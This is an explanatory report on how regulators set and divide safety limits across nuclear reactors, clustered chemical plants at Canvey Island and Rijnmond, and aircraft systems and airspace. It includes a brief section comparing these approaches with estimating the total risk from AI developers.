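A per-reactor limit is practical because regulators license reactors individually and most risk assessments cover a single reactor. A site limit would also allow a new reactor less risk beside existing reactors than on an empty site. Building it on the empty site would protect the people at the existing one, but it might do little to reduce the country's total risk.

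The question came up again in the early 2000s, when companies were proposing modular plants made up of several small reactors. Suppose twelve modules, each with a twelfth of the fuel, replace one large reactor. A per-reactor benchmark would allow the modular plant twelve times as many core-damage accidents as the large reactor, while a per-site benchmark would require each module to be twelve times as safe. Neither benchmark accounts for the size of the release, and an accident in one module could release only about a twelfth as much radioactive material. If harm were proportional to the amount released, the per-reactor benchmark would leave expected harm unchanged and the per-site benchmark would cut it to a twelfth. But an earthquake that damaged all twelve modules could still cause a release as large as the big reactor's.

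The same multiplication works worldwide, where a little over 400 power reactors are in operation. If each just met the US benchmarks, core damage would occur about once every 25 years on average, and a large early release about once every 250. These figures are illustrative, because many reactors have lower estimated risks and other countries set their own standards. Estimates can also be too low. Nussey and colleagues cite a 1988 HSE paper which concluded that the risk from a nuclear plant might be up to ten times higher once analysts allowed for causes of failure they could not quantify.

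### Why Weinberg wanted safer reactors

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used this kind of arithmetic to argue that a larger nuclear industry would need safer reactors. In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen had estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one meltdown every 200 years. Weinberg considered a future in which nuclear power supplied much of the world's energy, which would take thousands of reactors. At the same rate, 5,000 reactors would have a meltdown every four years.

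Getting back to one meltdown every 200 years would require each of the 5,000 reactors to be fifty times safer, with one meltdown per million reactor-years. In a 1984 article in *Science*, Weinberg and Irving Spiewak acknowledged that existing reactors appeared as safe as other accepted sources of electricity, particularly hydroelectric dams. But they thought a second era of nuclear growth might require reactors kept safe by the laws of physics and chemistry, without needing operators or machinery to step in.

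The objection from benefits applies here too, since 5,000 reactors would produce fifty times as much electricity as 100 and might replace coal, which kills people through air pollution. Weinberg's argument is strongest when an accident has effects far beyond the plant that caused it. After Fukushima, Germany shut down eight reactors within months. If one meltdown can turn the public against reactors everywhere, the industry has reason to care about the total number of meltdowns as well as the number per unit of electricity.

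Weinberg also favoured putting reactors on a limited number of large sites, where operators could build experience and security would be easier. Grouping reactors this way might lower the world's total risk while raising the risk at each site, so a strict per-site limit would discourage it.

### Dividing a national limit among 1,000 plants

Weinberg's reasoning implies that the permitted risk per plant should fall as the number of plants rises. In the 1980s and 1990s, an advisory committee on flood defences in the Netherlands and the engineer Han Vrijling developed a method that quantifies this. It divides a national risk limit among the installations, a process called apportionment.

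As TU Delft sets it out, the national limit for an activity is:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

E is the expected number of deaths per year from that activity across the country. The standard deviation, σ, measures how far the yearly toll typically varies from this average, and k, usually 3, sets how much weight to give the variation. The "policy factor", β, is higher for risks that people choose and benefit from. *Safety Standards of Flood Defenses* (Vrijling, Schweckendiek and Kanning, 2011) gives it a value of 100 for mountaineering, 1 for driving a car and 0.01 for living near a station that sells liquefied petroleum gas.

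Including the standard deviation makes the limit stricter for rare disasters. Compare a 1-in-100 chance of one death with a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the small accident and 1 for the large one. (The textbook prints about 0.1 for both, because its formula for the variance multiplies by the number of deaths instead of its square.)

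The limit for one installation follows in five steps:

1. Suppose that a country has n independent installations, and that each has a small probability p per year of an accident that kills exactly N people.
2. The expected number of deaths is npN, and the standard deviation is very nearly N√(np).
3. The national limit therefore becomes npN + kN√(np) ≤ 100β.
4. If such accidents are rare across the whole country, npN is much smaller than the other term. Dropping it leaves kN√(np) ≤ 100β.
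5. Dividing by kN√n and squaring both sides gives p ≤ [100β/(k√n)]² / N².

This is an F-N limit line with α = 2 and C = [100β/(k√n)]². When β = 0.03, k = 3 and n = 1,000, C is [3/(3√1,000)]² = 10<sup>−3</sup>, the value in the Dutch line for hazardous establishments.

Because C is proportional to 1/n, each plant's allowance halves if the number of plants doubles. If one plant splits into two companies and the regulator raises n from 1,000 to 1,001, every plant's allowance shrinks slightly and the total stays the same. If the regulator leaves n at 1,000, splitting increases the total as before.

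The approximation in the fourth step is close for large accidents. With these values, the national limit is 3. A thousand plants on the line would total 3.01 for accidents with 100 deaths and 3.1 for accidents with ten, but 4 for accidents with a single death, where the approximation is no longer accurate.

The assumption that each plant can have only one size of accident matters much more. If each plant's curve instead follows the line all the way from one death to 1,000, the left-hand side of the national limit comes to about 12.6, more than four times the allowed value. The country would then break the national limit even though every plant met the local line derived from it. Evans and Verlander's objection to judging a curve by its worst point applies here too, since a curve that touches the line once and a curve that follows it throughout both pass.

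The match with the Dutch line shows only that the line is compatible with one possible national limit, not that this limit is the right one. A policy factor of 0.03 lies between the listed values of 0.01 and 0.1, and TU Delft says only that the formula corresponds to the existing requirement if the three numbers have these values. Jongejan says that the model includes the policy factor to "make ends meet". He calls the reasoning behind the method controversial because it assumes that people ought to accept the risks they have put up with in the past.

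Equal shares are another simplification. Jongejan thinks the country should ideally divide the limit according to what it would cost each plant to reduce its risk a little further, but considers this too complicated in practice. As a rough substitute, he suggests dividing the quantity of each hazardous substance at a plant by the threshold for that substance in European law, and giving each plant a share in proportion to the result. If one plant held twice the threshold quantity of one substance and another held four times the threshold for a different substance, they would get one-third and two-thirds of the limit. He concedes that this method is hardly scientific and offers it mainly to start a debate.

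For about 100 Dutch dike rings, which are areas surrounded by flood defences and high ground, TU Delft uses β = 0.1 in the formula and gets C = 0.11 for each ring, about 110 times the value for a chemical plant. A factor of ten comes from there being fewer dike rings than chemical plants, and a factor of about eleven comes from the judgement that people benefit more from living behind a dike than beside a chemical plant.

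Vrijling and colleagues further divide the target for each dike ring among its sections. A breach in any section floods the area, so each section's target is stricter than the ring's. They also allow for length, because a longer dike is more likely to have a weak spot.

The assumption of independence is hard to apply to dikes, since one storm can threaten several dike rings at once. If all n installations always failed together, the standard deviation would be nN√p instead of N√(np), and C would be [100β/(kn)]². For 1,000 chemical plants, with the other values unchanged, C would be one in a million, which is a thousand times stricter than the current Dutch line.

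## The Canvey Island and Rijnmond studies of clustered plants

In the 1970s, British and Dutch authorities each set out to calculate the risk from hazardous plants that stood close together but had different owners. The British study covered Canvey Island and the nearby shore of the Thames estuary. The Dutch work began with six installations in Rijnmond, the industrial area between Rotterdam and the North Sea, and then looked for an affordable way to assess all the others.

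### Why ministers wanted to know the total

About 33,000 people lived on Canvey Island in 1978, and the only two roads off it met at a single roundabout. British Gas had a liquefied natural gas terminal on the island, and Texaco and London and Coastal Oil Wharves had tank farms there. Oil refineries and a Fisons plant that stored ammonia stood on the mainland nearby. Two more companies, Occidental and United Refineries, had permission to build refineries on the island.

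The residents' MP, Sir Bernard Braine, described the study's origins in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1978). In July 1974 he had held up House of Commons business overnight with a speech about the island's dangers. The government then opened a public inquiry into whether to revoke United Refineries' permission. The inspector recommended revoking it. One of the inquiry's assessors also suggested studying all the risks in the area together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one plant would affect another.

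Ministers postponed their decision on the refinery and in 1976 asked for the study. HSE was responsible for it, but analysts at the UK Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate did the technical work. In a written answer in Hansard (1978), a minister called it the first such inquiry in Britain and probably in the world. The study covered the existing plants, the two proposed refineries, a planned extension to a Mobil plant, and dangerous substances moving through the area by road, rail, pipeline and ship. It took two years and, according to Braine, cost £400,000.

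### From a burst tank to a number of casualties

The analysts worked in stages:

1. They visited each plant to learn what it handled and what could go wrong.
2. They picked out the accidents that could cause a number of casualties, such as a cloud of gas drifting towards houses before it ignited.
3. They estimated how likely each accident was.
4. They estimated how many casualties it would cause.
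5. They assessed the resulting risk in selected districts, five of them on Canvey Island.

HSE told the team to err on the side of pessimism. Its report, published in June 1978, found that people in the area faced about three times the average risk elsewhere in the country. The British Gas terminal accounted for about a third of the total risk from existing plants. The recommended improvements would cut the total by half, and probably by three-quarters.

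Braine told Parliament that residents would still face above-average risk after all the improvements. If the threefold figure refers to the same risk that the improvements would reduce, his claim holds for the lower estimated reduction of half, which would leave the area at 1.5 times the average, but not for the higher one of three-quarters, which would leave it at 0.75 times.

Braine had a stronger objection to the average itself. The study area was nine miles long, and a family beside the gas terminal was clearly in more danger than a family two miles away. He guessed that the risk next to the terminal was ten times greater than elsewhere, and asked for a new assessment of the people living closest. The minister replied that the five Canvey districts were all fairly close to the island's installations, but gave no separate figure for the people beside the terminal.

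### What the combined study found

Some of the report's findings could have come from a careful review of one plant, but others depended on looking at the whole area. According to the report, none of the companies had systematically examined the few serious accidents that could hurt people in the surrounding community. Ships and road tankers carried dangerous cargoes between sites, so the recommendations included enforcing an eight-knot speed limit in the estuary and considering a new road. A review limited to each plant's own equipment could easily have missed both measures.

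Calculating the total risk also showed which sites to make safer first. If one terminal accounts for a third of the total, halving its risk cuts the total by a sixth, while halving the risk from a plant that accounts for 3% cuts it by only 1.5%.

The report described how an accident could spread. If one storage tank exploded, metal splinters might pierce other tanks and pipes, and burning liquid could reach people's homes. HSE recommended larger containment walls around the two tank farms. The government said in Hansard (1979) that concern about Canvey had arisen from the number of hazardous plants in a small area and how an accident at one might affect the others, more than from any single plant.

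An invented example shows why these effects matter when adding up risks. Suppose two neighbouring tanks each have a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of exploding from an internal fault, and half of such explosions would set off the other tank. Each owner, looking only at its own equipment, would report a risk of 1 in 10,000. Each tank's true risk would be 1.5 in 10,000, because its neighbour can also set it off. The chance of both exploding in the same year would be about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 million if the explosions were independent.

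A total also depends on what the owners disclose. In July 1978 a local newspaper quoted the chairman of British Gas as saying the company was handling no liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) at Canvey. HSE's report said the terminal stored it, and the minister confirmed this. The government later said the terminal held over 12,000 tons at the time of the report.

### Whether improvements make room for new plants

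HSE concluded that none of the existing plants had to close and that all three proposed developments could go ahead with suitable changes. If every company made the recommended improvements, Canvey would be safer than in 1978, even with the new plants. Braine called this "a lunatic conclusion", and about a thousand residents at a public meeting remained unconvinced.

The two sides were using different baselines. Suppose the existing plants have a risk of 100 units, improvements cut this to 40, and the new developments add 10. HSE could truthfully say that the total had halved, from 100 to 50, and Braine that the new developments had raised it by a quarter, from 40 to 50.

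Braine seems to have had the stronger argument. HSE believed it could legally require the improvements whether or not anybody built a refinery, so residents could reasonably expect to keep the whole reduction. HSE could still have defended the developments by showing that a total of 50 was acceptable, but that would have required a limit on the total, which Britain didn't have.

Braine also complained that the report contained little about evacuation and left out an appendix in which British Gas played down the danger of explosions involving liquefied natural gas. He claimed that American criteria would have closed the terminal "tomorrow". He may have exaggerated, but the same estimated risk could be acceptable under one country's rules and not under another's.

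### Why the second report found lower risks

Responses to the first report mostly concerned its method and the size of the risks, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a reference work on industrial accidents. The consultants Cremer & Warner published their own analysis in 1980 (listed in the references of Cohen and Davies, *The Wider Implications of the Canvey Island Study*, 1984). HSE commissioned further work and published a second report in 1981. The revised method gave "rather lower" risks.

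The plants had changed too. By April 1979 British Gas had emptied an LPG pipeline and was cutting its stock from over 12,000 tons to about 3,000. One of the two ships that delivered liquefied natural gas had extra deck protection, and Fisons was regularly checking the purity of its ammonia.

A fall in estimated risk between the two reports could therefore reflect safer plants, a different calculation, or both. To separate the two effects, an analyst would have to apply the 1981 method to the plants as they were in 1978. A regulator that tracks total risk over many years needs to recalculate earlier totals whenever the method changes, or it may mistake a new assumption for an improvement in safety.

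The best-known figure from the second report is the chance of an accident at Canvey that would kill or seriously injure at least 1,500 people. HSE's later guidance on tolerable risk, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation now publishes, puts this at about 1 in 5,000 per year after improvements, and describes the estimate as more likely to be too high than too low. The guidance lists it in the same table as the chance of a tidal surge too large for the Thames Barrier, which is 1 in 1,000 per year.

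### What happened to the refineries and the housing

The market and further official decisions also affected what companies would build. Occidental had already stopped work on its half-built refinery and in 1978 deferred it indefinitely for commercial reasons. Refineries in Britain were using only 67% of their capacity, so the market did more than the risk assessment to stop the project. Mobil was building its extension by April 1979, though it couldn't open until HSE was satisfied that it was safe. The government planned to reopen the inquiry into United Refineries' permission so that people could respond to HSE's findings.

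HSE suggested keeping new housing developments at least a kilometre from each potentially hazardous plant. Many people already lived inside that distance, and HSE saw no case for moving them. The local council proposed to let individual owners build between existing houses or replace old ones, and HSE did not object, so the number of people at risk could still rise a little.

Castle Point Borough Council's *Major industrial accidents* still lists two sites on Canvey Island in the higher category under Britain's major-hazard rules. The operator of each site must produce a separate safety report for the Health and Safety Executive.

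### The Rijnmond pilot study

Rijnmond was a much larger problem. About a million people lived in an area of 15 by 40 kilometres with a vast complex of oil and chemical plants, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The local public authority chose six installations for a pilot study and hired Cremer & Warner to carry it out. Ale, who had worked on Dutch risk policy since its early years, says in *Better science does not make decisions easier* (2014) that the study was meant to test whether risk calculations could give meaningful results at all.

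The consultants followed much the same steps as HSE's later RISKAT method, beginning with every failure they could identify, from a leaking joint to a burst vessel. They mapped individual risk, drew F-N curves and calculated an average number of deaths per year among employees and neighbours.

The Rijnmond Public Authority also asked the Battelle Institute to check the work. In the authority's *Review of Specific Calculation Methods for the Rijnmond Safety Study*, Battelle broadly agreed with the choice of models. Its task included recalculating selected cases to show how different models might change the estimated consequences.

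Even after this effort, the final figures were generally accurate only to within a factor of ten in either direction, and in some cases perhaps a factor of a hundred. If the estimate was one accident in 10,000 years, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 1,000 years to one in 100,000, so the estimate could not show whether a limit of, say, one in 5,000 had been met.

Ale says the potential for disaster from just these six installations was already high compared with, for instance, the risk of floods in the Netherlands. Industry did not want this to become common knowledge, and the societal risk results stayed secret for about five years. By then, Dutch rules required companies to calculate and publish such risks.

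### Estimating risk from a whole industrial area

The authority was also compiling an inventory of every installation in Rijnmond that could cause a major accident. It wanted to know the risk from the entire area, but the pilot's method was far too laborious to repeat for each installation. The authority therefore commissioned a study of cheaper methods, which Cox and Comer describe in *Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant*.

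Like the full method, their simplified version starts with a complete list of possible failures. Analysts match each failure to the most similar one in a standard set, whose consequences a computer has already calculated. They then add together the frequencies of failures that match the same standard case. The computer combines the results with data on local weather, population and sources of ignition, and produces totals for each unit, each plant, and all the plants together.

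A cruder method describes each unit with just two numbers, how often it is likely to fail and how far the harm could reach. These give a curve of risk that falls with distance from the unit. Overlaying the curves for all the units on one map gives a rough picture of the combined risk.

The table shows the estimated labour for each method. A unit is one working section of a plant, such as a group of storage tanks. The last column applies the estimates to an invented area with 500 units.

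| Method | Person-days to set up | Person-days per unit | Person-days for 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full analysis | 0 | 25 | 12,500 |
| Simplified, with a standard set of failures | 190 | 2.6 | 1,490 |
| Two numbers per unit | 180 | 1.3 | 830 |

The simplified method would take less labour than full analysis from the ninth unit onwards. Cox and Comer expected it to be only slightly less accurate, partly because people could check its intermediate results by hand. They thought the two-number method would be significantly less accurate but good enough for ranking hazards. These were forecasts from a feasibility study, and the labour figures assumed experienced analysts.

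The cheaper methods also make it easy to overlook accidents that spread. They assess failures one at a time and add the results, so an analyst who expects a fire at one plant to burst a tank at another has to include that chain of events as a separate failure.

In 1981 work began on SAFETI, a computer program that could automatically calculate many more scenarios than had been practical before. According to Ale, the first version, completed in 1984, had 400,000 lines of code and needed a mainframe.

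### How much the answers depended on assumptions

Faster computers could not improve the failure rates. Ale recalls that the basic frequencies sometimes had weak historical support and were sometimes "the result of an afternoon negotiation between experts". Users also forgot the conditions attached to these frequencies. The standard frequency for vessel failure already assumed that the vessel didn't vibrate, yet some analysts lowered it to give companies credit for reducing vibration.

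HSE faced similar doubts. Nussey and colleagues say that published failure rates for the same equipment can differ by a factor of ten or more. A few accident scenarios usually account for most of the risk at any given distance from a plant, so an error in the frequency of one of them can change the result considerably.

Adding plants together doesn't necessarily average out such errors. If analysts use the same failure rate for every pressure vessel in an area and it is ten times too high, the estimates for all the vessels will be too high. Comparisons are more reliable because the same error affects both estimates. An analyst could be wrong by a factor of ten about the total risk at Canvey and still be right that a set of improvements would cut it by half.

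Cox and Comer therefore put getting the relative sizes of risks right ahead of getting the absolute level right. That order is sensible for deciding which plant to improve first, but the absolute level matters most for enforcing a limit on total risk.

### Five neighbouring sites without a total

HSE did not make the Canvey approach its normal practice. *An Example of HSE's Assessment of Major Hazards*, by the HSE officials Pantony and Smith, describes a request from a district council that was planning development around five neighbouring sites owned by five companies. The paper calls the area "Riverside" to conceal its identity. HSE told the council that it would not carry out a Canvey-type assessment, because it lacked the resources and data to work out all the probabilities and doubted that they would help with planning advice.

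Officials calculated how far away a serious fire, explosion or toxic release could cause harm, and drew circles on a map. They advised against housing estates and other crowded developments within 500 metres of the sites, and asked the council to consult them about schools and hospitals within 1,000 metres.

This advice was quick to produce and easy to apply, but drawing overlapping circles doesn't add up the risks. A house inside one circle and a house inside all five get the same advice, although the second may face several times the risk. The advice would also stay the same if the companies made every accident ten times rarer, as long as the largest accident stayed the same size.

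Nussey and colleagues recount that a public inquiry in 1981 criticised HSE for not quantifying risk. The agency then developed RISKAT. Looking back, HSE's specialists thought the Canvey assessments had been expensive but had helped people avoid fruitless arguments about the worst imaginable accident.

### A benchmark for other ports

HSE sought particular improvements at the Canvey plants and never used the Canvey total as a limit on them. A company could choose a different measure if it showed that the alternative was equally safe. A written answer in Hansard (1981) reports three enforcement notices between June 1978 and October 1981, all served on one installation, and one prosecution.

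A decade after the second Canvey report, a government advisory committee did use the report's estimate as a benchmark. The committee was studying the transport of dangerous substances and needed a level of societal risk that was just tolerable. Based on the report, it chose a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that killed 500 people. It drew an F-N line through this point and used the line as a first test for other ports. Under this test, an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be ten times rarer.

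The committee justified this partly on the grounds that public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had scrutinised Canvey. That gave the figure more authority than one chosen in private. But using it also made a risk one community had lived with the standard for others. At 50 deaths, the line allows one accident in 500 years, ten times the frequency allowed by the criterion HSE proposed in 2001 for a major industrial site.

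The committee's treatment of ports of different sizes was more original. It calculated Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous goods and multiplied this by another port's tonnage to get a "scrutiny level", at which officials should look more closely. For a port with a tenth of Canvey's tonnage, that level would be a 1-in-50,000 chance per year of 500 deaths. A port with twice Canvey's tonnage still had to stay below the fixed limit of 1 in 5,000, which was the most risk the committee thought one community should bear.

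To estimate the national risk, the committee multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne by the total tonnage of dangerous goods that British ports handled. It could not decide whether the result, or any other figure, should count as intolerable, so Britain had no agreed limit to compare the total with. The Dutch societal risk criterion applies to each establishment separately, so it doesn't cap the total for Rijnmond either.

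### What carries over to AI developers

Like the companies at Canvey, each AI developer controls its own operations, while the same people are exposed to the risks from all of them. No company at Canvey was well placed to calculate the total risk, because it would have needed detailed information about its neighbours. Pantony and Smith likewise say that only HSE could give an impartial overview of the five Riverside sites. The companies there had reservations about HSE's approach but let its officials visit and answered their questions. Anyone calculating the total risk from AI would need similar access to every major developer and would have to check what the developers said about themselves.

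The comparison is weaker for location. Danger from a chemical plant falls with distance, so HSE could protect people by keeping new houses a kilometre away. Distance doesn't offer the same protection from an AI model, which can help someone cause harm on another continent. Nor can anyone list every copy of an open-weight model the way Rijnmond's authority could list every hazardous installation in its area.

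Chemical analysts could also rely on physics. Their knowledge had gaps, and Ale recalls that people once considered explosions of unconfined gas clouds physically impossible. But researchers could release gas in large-scale tests and improve their models. Gas also doesn't adapt to safeguards, while a person refused by one AI model can try another.

The biggest difference is that the Rijnmond analysts had data on pipes, tanks and valves that had failed in ordinary use, while there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so estimates have to rely much more on judgement. Even with that data, the Rijnmond analysts could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023) describes the rules for hazardous industry as almost always responses to major accidents. A government that regulated AI the same way would have no limit in place before the first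 catastrophe.

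## How aviation divides a safety target among aircraft systems and airspace

In the 1960s, British officials started with a limit on the total risk for aircraft, something nobody set at Canvey or Rijnmond, and divided it among the parts. The result was a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition. A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as losing every cockpit display in cloud, and it may have several causes.

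The limit applies to each condition rather than to the whole aircraft, so it allows more accidents than it seems to. If each aircraft in the hypothetical fleet had 100 conditions exactly at the limit, the fleet would average 100 catastrophic failures every eleven years instead of one.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The calculation dates from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance for airliners (circular AC 25.1309-1B), sets out the reasoning:

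1. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems, such as electrical or control systems, caused roughly 10% of these accidents.
3. They concluded that all catastrophic failures of a new aircraft's systems together should happen less than once in ten million flight hours (10<sup>−7</sup> per hour).
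4. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.
5. They gave each condition an equal share, 10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>, or one in a billion per flight hour.

Officials made the fourth assumption because checking the total directly would have meant analysing every hazard, which the FAA calls "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". In *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older version of their guidance, European regulators wrote that they had "arbitrarily" assumed about 100 conditions, since nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total until analysts have assessed all its systems together numerically.

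Accounts differ even on the accident rate. An article in the aviation magazine Vertical starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Ten percent of that is four per ten million hours, which the article says regulators tightened to one per ten million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer. The other account also reaches 10<sup>−7</sup>, but by matching past performance. The accident rate and the 10% share are rough estimates, the total is a policy choice, and the division into 100 equal shares is a convention.

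The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses Concorde's figures. It says they are not goals for accident rates, and it justifies keeping them by results, because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. Less severe conditions have looser limits:

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect on people | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |
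| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |

The law requires catastrophic conditions to be "extremely improbable", and the circular gives manufacturers one way to show this. Because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA can accept an estimate up to three times the catastrophic limit. If an aircraft had 100 conditions at that level, the total would be three times the original target.

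### What "average probability per flight hour" means

The FAA defines this average as the number of times a condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, an analyst defines a typical flight, calculates the chance of the condition occurring during it, and divides by the flight's length in hours. If the chance is four in a billion and the flight lasts five hours, the average is 0.8 in a billion per hour, which meets the limit.

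Averaging risk over a whole flight can hide a danger that exists for only a few minutes. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a five-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash on each five-hour flight. Averaged over the flight, this is one in a billion per hour. The FAA tells manufacturers to divide such a probability by one hour instead, so the fault counts as five in a billion per hour and does not meet the safety target.

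MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, an article on a personal website, disputes this. It argues that dividing by flight length treats short-haul and long-haul aircraft equally, and that it shouldn't matter when during the flight the danger occurs. The same aircraft can therefore pass or fail depending on the unit chosen.

An average over a fleet also hides aircraft that are flying with an undetected fault. In an example from MathPages, a hidden fault that leaves an aircraft one failure away from disaster arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics find each fault after ten flights, 70 flights take place in that condition, but the same seven faults lead to 70,000 such flights if mechanics check only every 10,000 flights.

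This problem has occurred in practice. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the current rule, describes the 1991 crash of a Lauda Air Boeing 767. The aircraft took off with a contaminated valve that no one had detected in a thrust reverser, the device that helps slow a jet after landing. A short circuit then combined with the faulty valve to deploy the reverser in flight, and 223 people died.

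The current rule adds two limits for catastrophes that need only two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present should be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the second failure should be around 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The FAA gives an example with seven combinations of failures that could each cause the same catastrophe. Adding their probabilities and dividing by the flight time of 2.5 hours gives about 0.9 in a billion per hour, which is within the overall limit. Three of the seven still don't comply with the rule, because they exceed one of the two added limits.

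### Why single failures and shared causes have their own rules

The FAA doesn't allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent.

Suppose, for example, that an aircraft has two control channels and can fly with either. Each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is one in ten billion, well within the limit. But if one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both channels, such as a fire beside their wiring, the chance of losing both rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times the limit.

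Multiplying the two probabilities assumes independence, so it can't reveal this mistake. Manufacturers therefore look for shared causes directly by examining equipment installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and errors in design or maintenance that could affect several parts at once.

Testing can't settle the matter either, because 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 114 years to accumulate a billion flight hours. The FAA allows manufacturers to disregard a failure that any experienced person would agree would not happen, but it forbids them to use probability calculations to make that case.

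### What happens above 100 conditions

If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each still gets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour, so the permitted total rises to three in ten million. By contrast, the Dutch formula for dividing a national limit among chemical plants shrinks each plant's share as the number of plants grows.

The FAA expects manufacturers to assess all the systems together and check that the whole aircraft meets the requirements, but its guidance sets no limit on the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions. For each condition, an analyst must add up the probabilities of all the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a manufacturer split one condition into two, each would have its own limit and the permitted risk would double. Early discussions with the FAA about the list of conditions make this harder but don't remove the incentive.

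Even with exactly 100 conditions, an aircraft type can meet the limit for each one and still be expected to have catastrophic failures. "Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. If a type flies 100 million hours, a condition at the limit would occur 0.1 times on average, so engineers can reasonably say they don't expect it. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, there would be ten occurrences on average. In practice many conditions will be well below their limits, which is one reason the real total could be much lower.

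The FAA would like such failures never to occur on any airliner, but it decides on each aircraft type separately. Ten types with the same flying hours could have a hundred catastrophic failures in total without any type breaking its limits. The circular divides a target among the systems of one aircraft but does not divide a target for all aircraft among their manufacturers.

### The British military's whole-aircraft targets

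Earlier versions of the British military rule *Design Safety Targets* led to cumulative targets for whole aircraft, and many aircraft in service still have such a target. Under the current seventh version, buyers of new aircraft are to set targets for individual failure conditions instead.

Unlike the FAA's circular, the rule treats the assumption of 100 conditions as something to check. It allows for fewer in some drones and simpler designs and for more in complex aircraft, and the Military Aviation Authority has to agree that the assumption is suitable. The limits vary accordingly:

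| Type of aircraft | Limit for each catastrophic condition, per flying hour |
|---|---|
| Based on a large civil airliner | 1 in a billion |
| Designed to military standards | 1 in 100 million, or looser for some types |
| Certified drone above 5,670 kg | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million |
| Certified drone up to 5,670 kg | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million |

The looser figures for drones are based on the assumption that a drone has no more than ten catastrophic conditions. A small drone with ten conditions, each with a probability of one in a million per flying hour, would have a total risk of one in 100,000 per flying hour, a hundred times the original target for an airliner. The authority has evidently accepted a higher total risk for drones, as well as dividing it among fewer conditions.

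*Design Safety Targets* treats a whole-aircraft figure as a starting point for dividing risk among systems, and the figure does not always have to be verified. If the military buys a version of a certified civil aircraft, nobody has to work back through the design to prove how each condition contributes to that figure. This saves a great deal of analysis but could let an error in the assumed number of conditions go unnoticed.

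### How planners choose a target for airspace

An aircraft with no faults can still collide with another. Planners who design routes and landing procedures work with a target level of safety, the accident rate that a whole system should not exceed. *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft guide from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, derives such targets from accident records.

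Its example covers large Western commercial jets from 1990 to 2002. They made 207.4 million flights lasting 378.5 million hours and had 129 fatal accidents. EUROCONTROL set aside those that air traffic management does not significantly influence, such as fires and structural failures, and sorted the other 65 by type:

| Type of accident | Number | Per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Flying into the ground or water while still under control | 34 | 16 |
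| Landing accident | 20 | 9.6 |
| Collision on a runway | 7 | 3.4 |
| Collision in the air | 3 | 1.4 |
| Loss of control after meeting another aircraft's wake | 1 | 0.5 |
| Collision on a taxiway | 0 | 0 |

EUROCONTROL counts a collision between two of these jets as two accidents, one for each aircraft, so it records a 1990 collision at Detroit twice.

Analysts then divide each type of accident by phase of flight, adjust for recent improvements, project the result to a future year and allow for uncertainty. Even aviation has too little data at this level of detail. When a rate rests on a single accident, the true rate could be anywhere from a twentieth of the estimate to five times the estimate. EUROCONTROL therefore also uses near misses and risk models. Between 1990 and 2003, British pilots and controllers reported 1,260 incidents in which commercial aircraft came too close, enough to show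 a clear downward trend. For taxiway collisions, EUROCONTROL used a model's estimate of 0.7 accidents instead of zero.

### Dividing collision risk by dimension or cause

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has a target for collisions between aircraft en route. EUROCONTROL gives it as five fatal accidents per billion flight hours *per dimension*.

Aircraft can be separated sideways, along their route or in height. Any one of these is enough to prevent a collision, so planners can attribute each collision to the dimension in which the intended separation failed. Because these categories don't overlap, their allowances can be added together, for a total of 15 per billion flight hours.

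This division lets planners change one kind of spacing without recalculating everything. On the North Atlantic, where airliners follow parallel tracks, moving the tracks closer together uses more of the sideways allowance. Reduced vertical separation, which cut the spacing at cruising heights from 2,000 feet to 1,000, uses more of the vertical allowance.

If the three allowances applied to all the hours in EUROCONTROL's dataset, they would permit between five and six fatal accidents. The dataset has one, over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. That is reassuring, but one accident is far too few to show that the true rate met the target.

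Dividing a target by cause has proved harder. ESARR 4, a European safety requirement, sets a target for accidents that air traffic management directly causes. EUROCONTROL found it surprisingly difficult to define which accidents count, because different groups draw the boundary differently and new technology may move it. Some navigation projects also affect cockpit safety or the aircraft's own systems. If each group leaves a shared cause to the other, neither target covers it.

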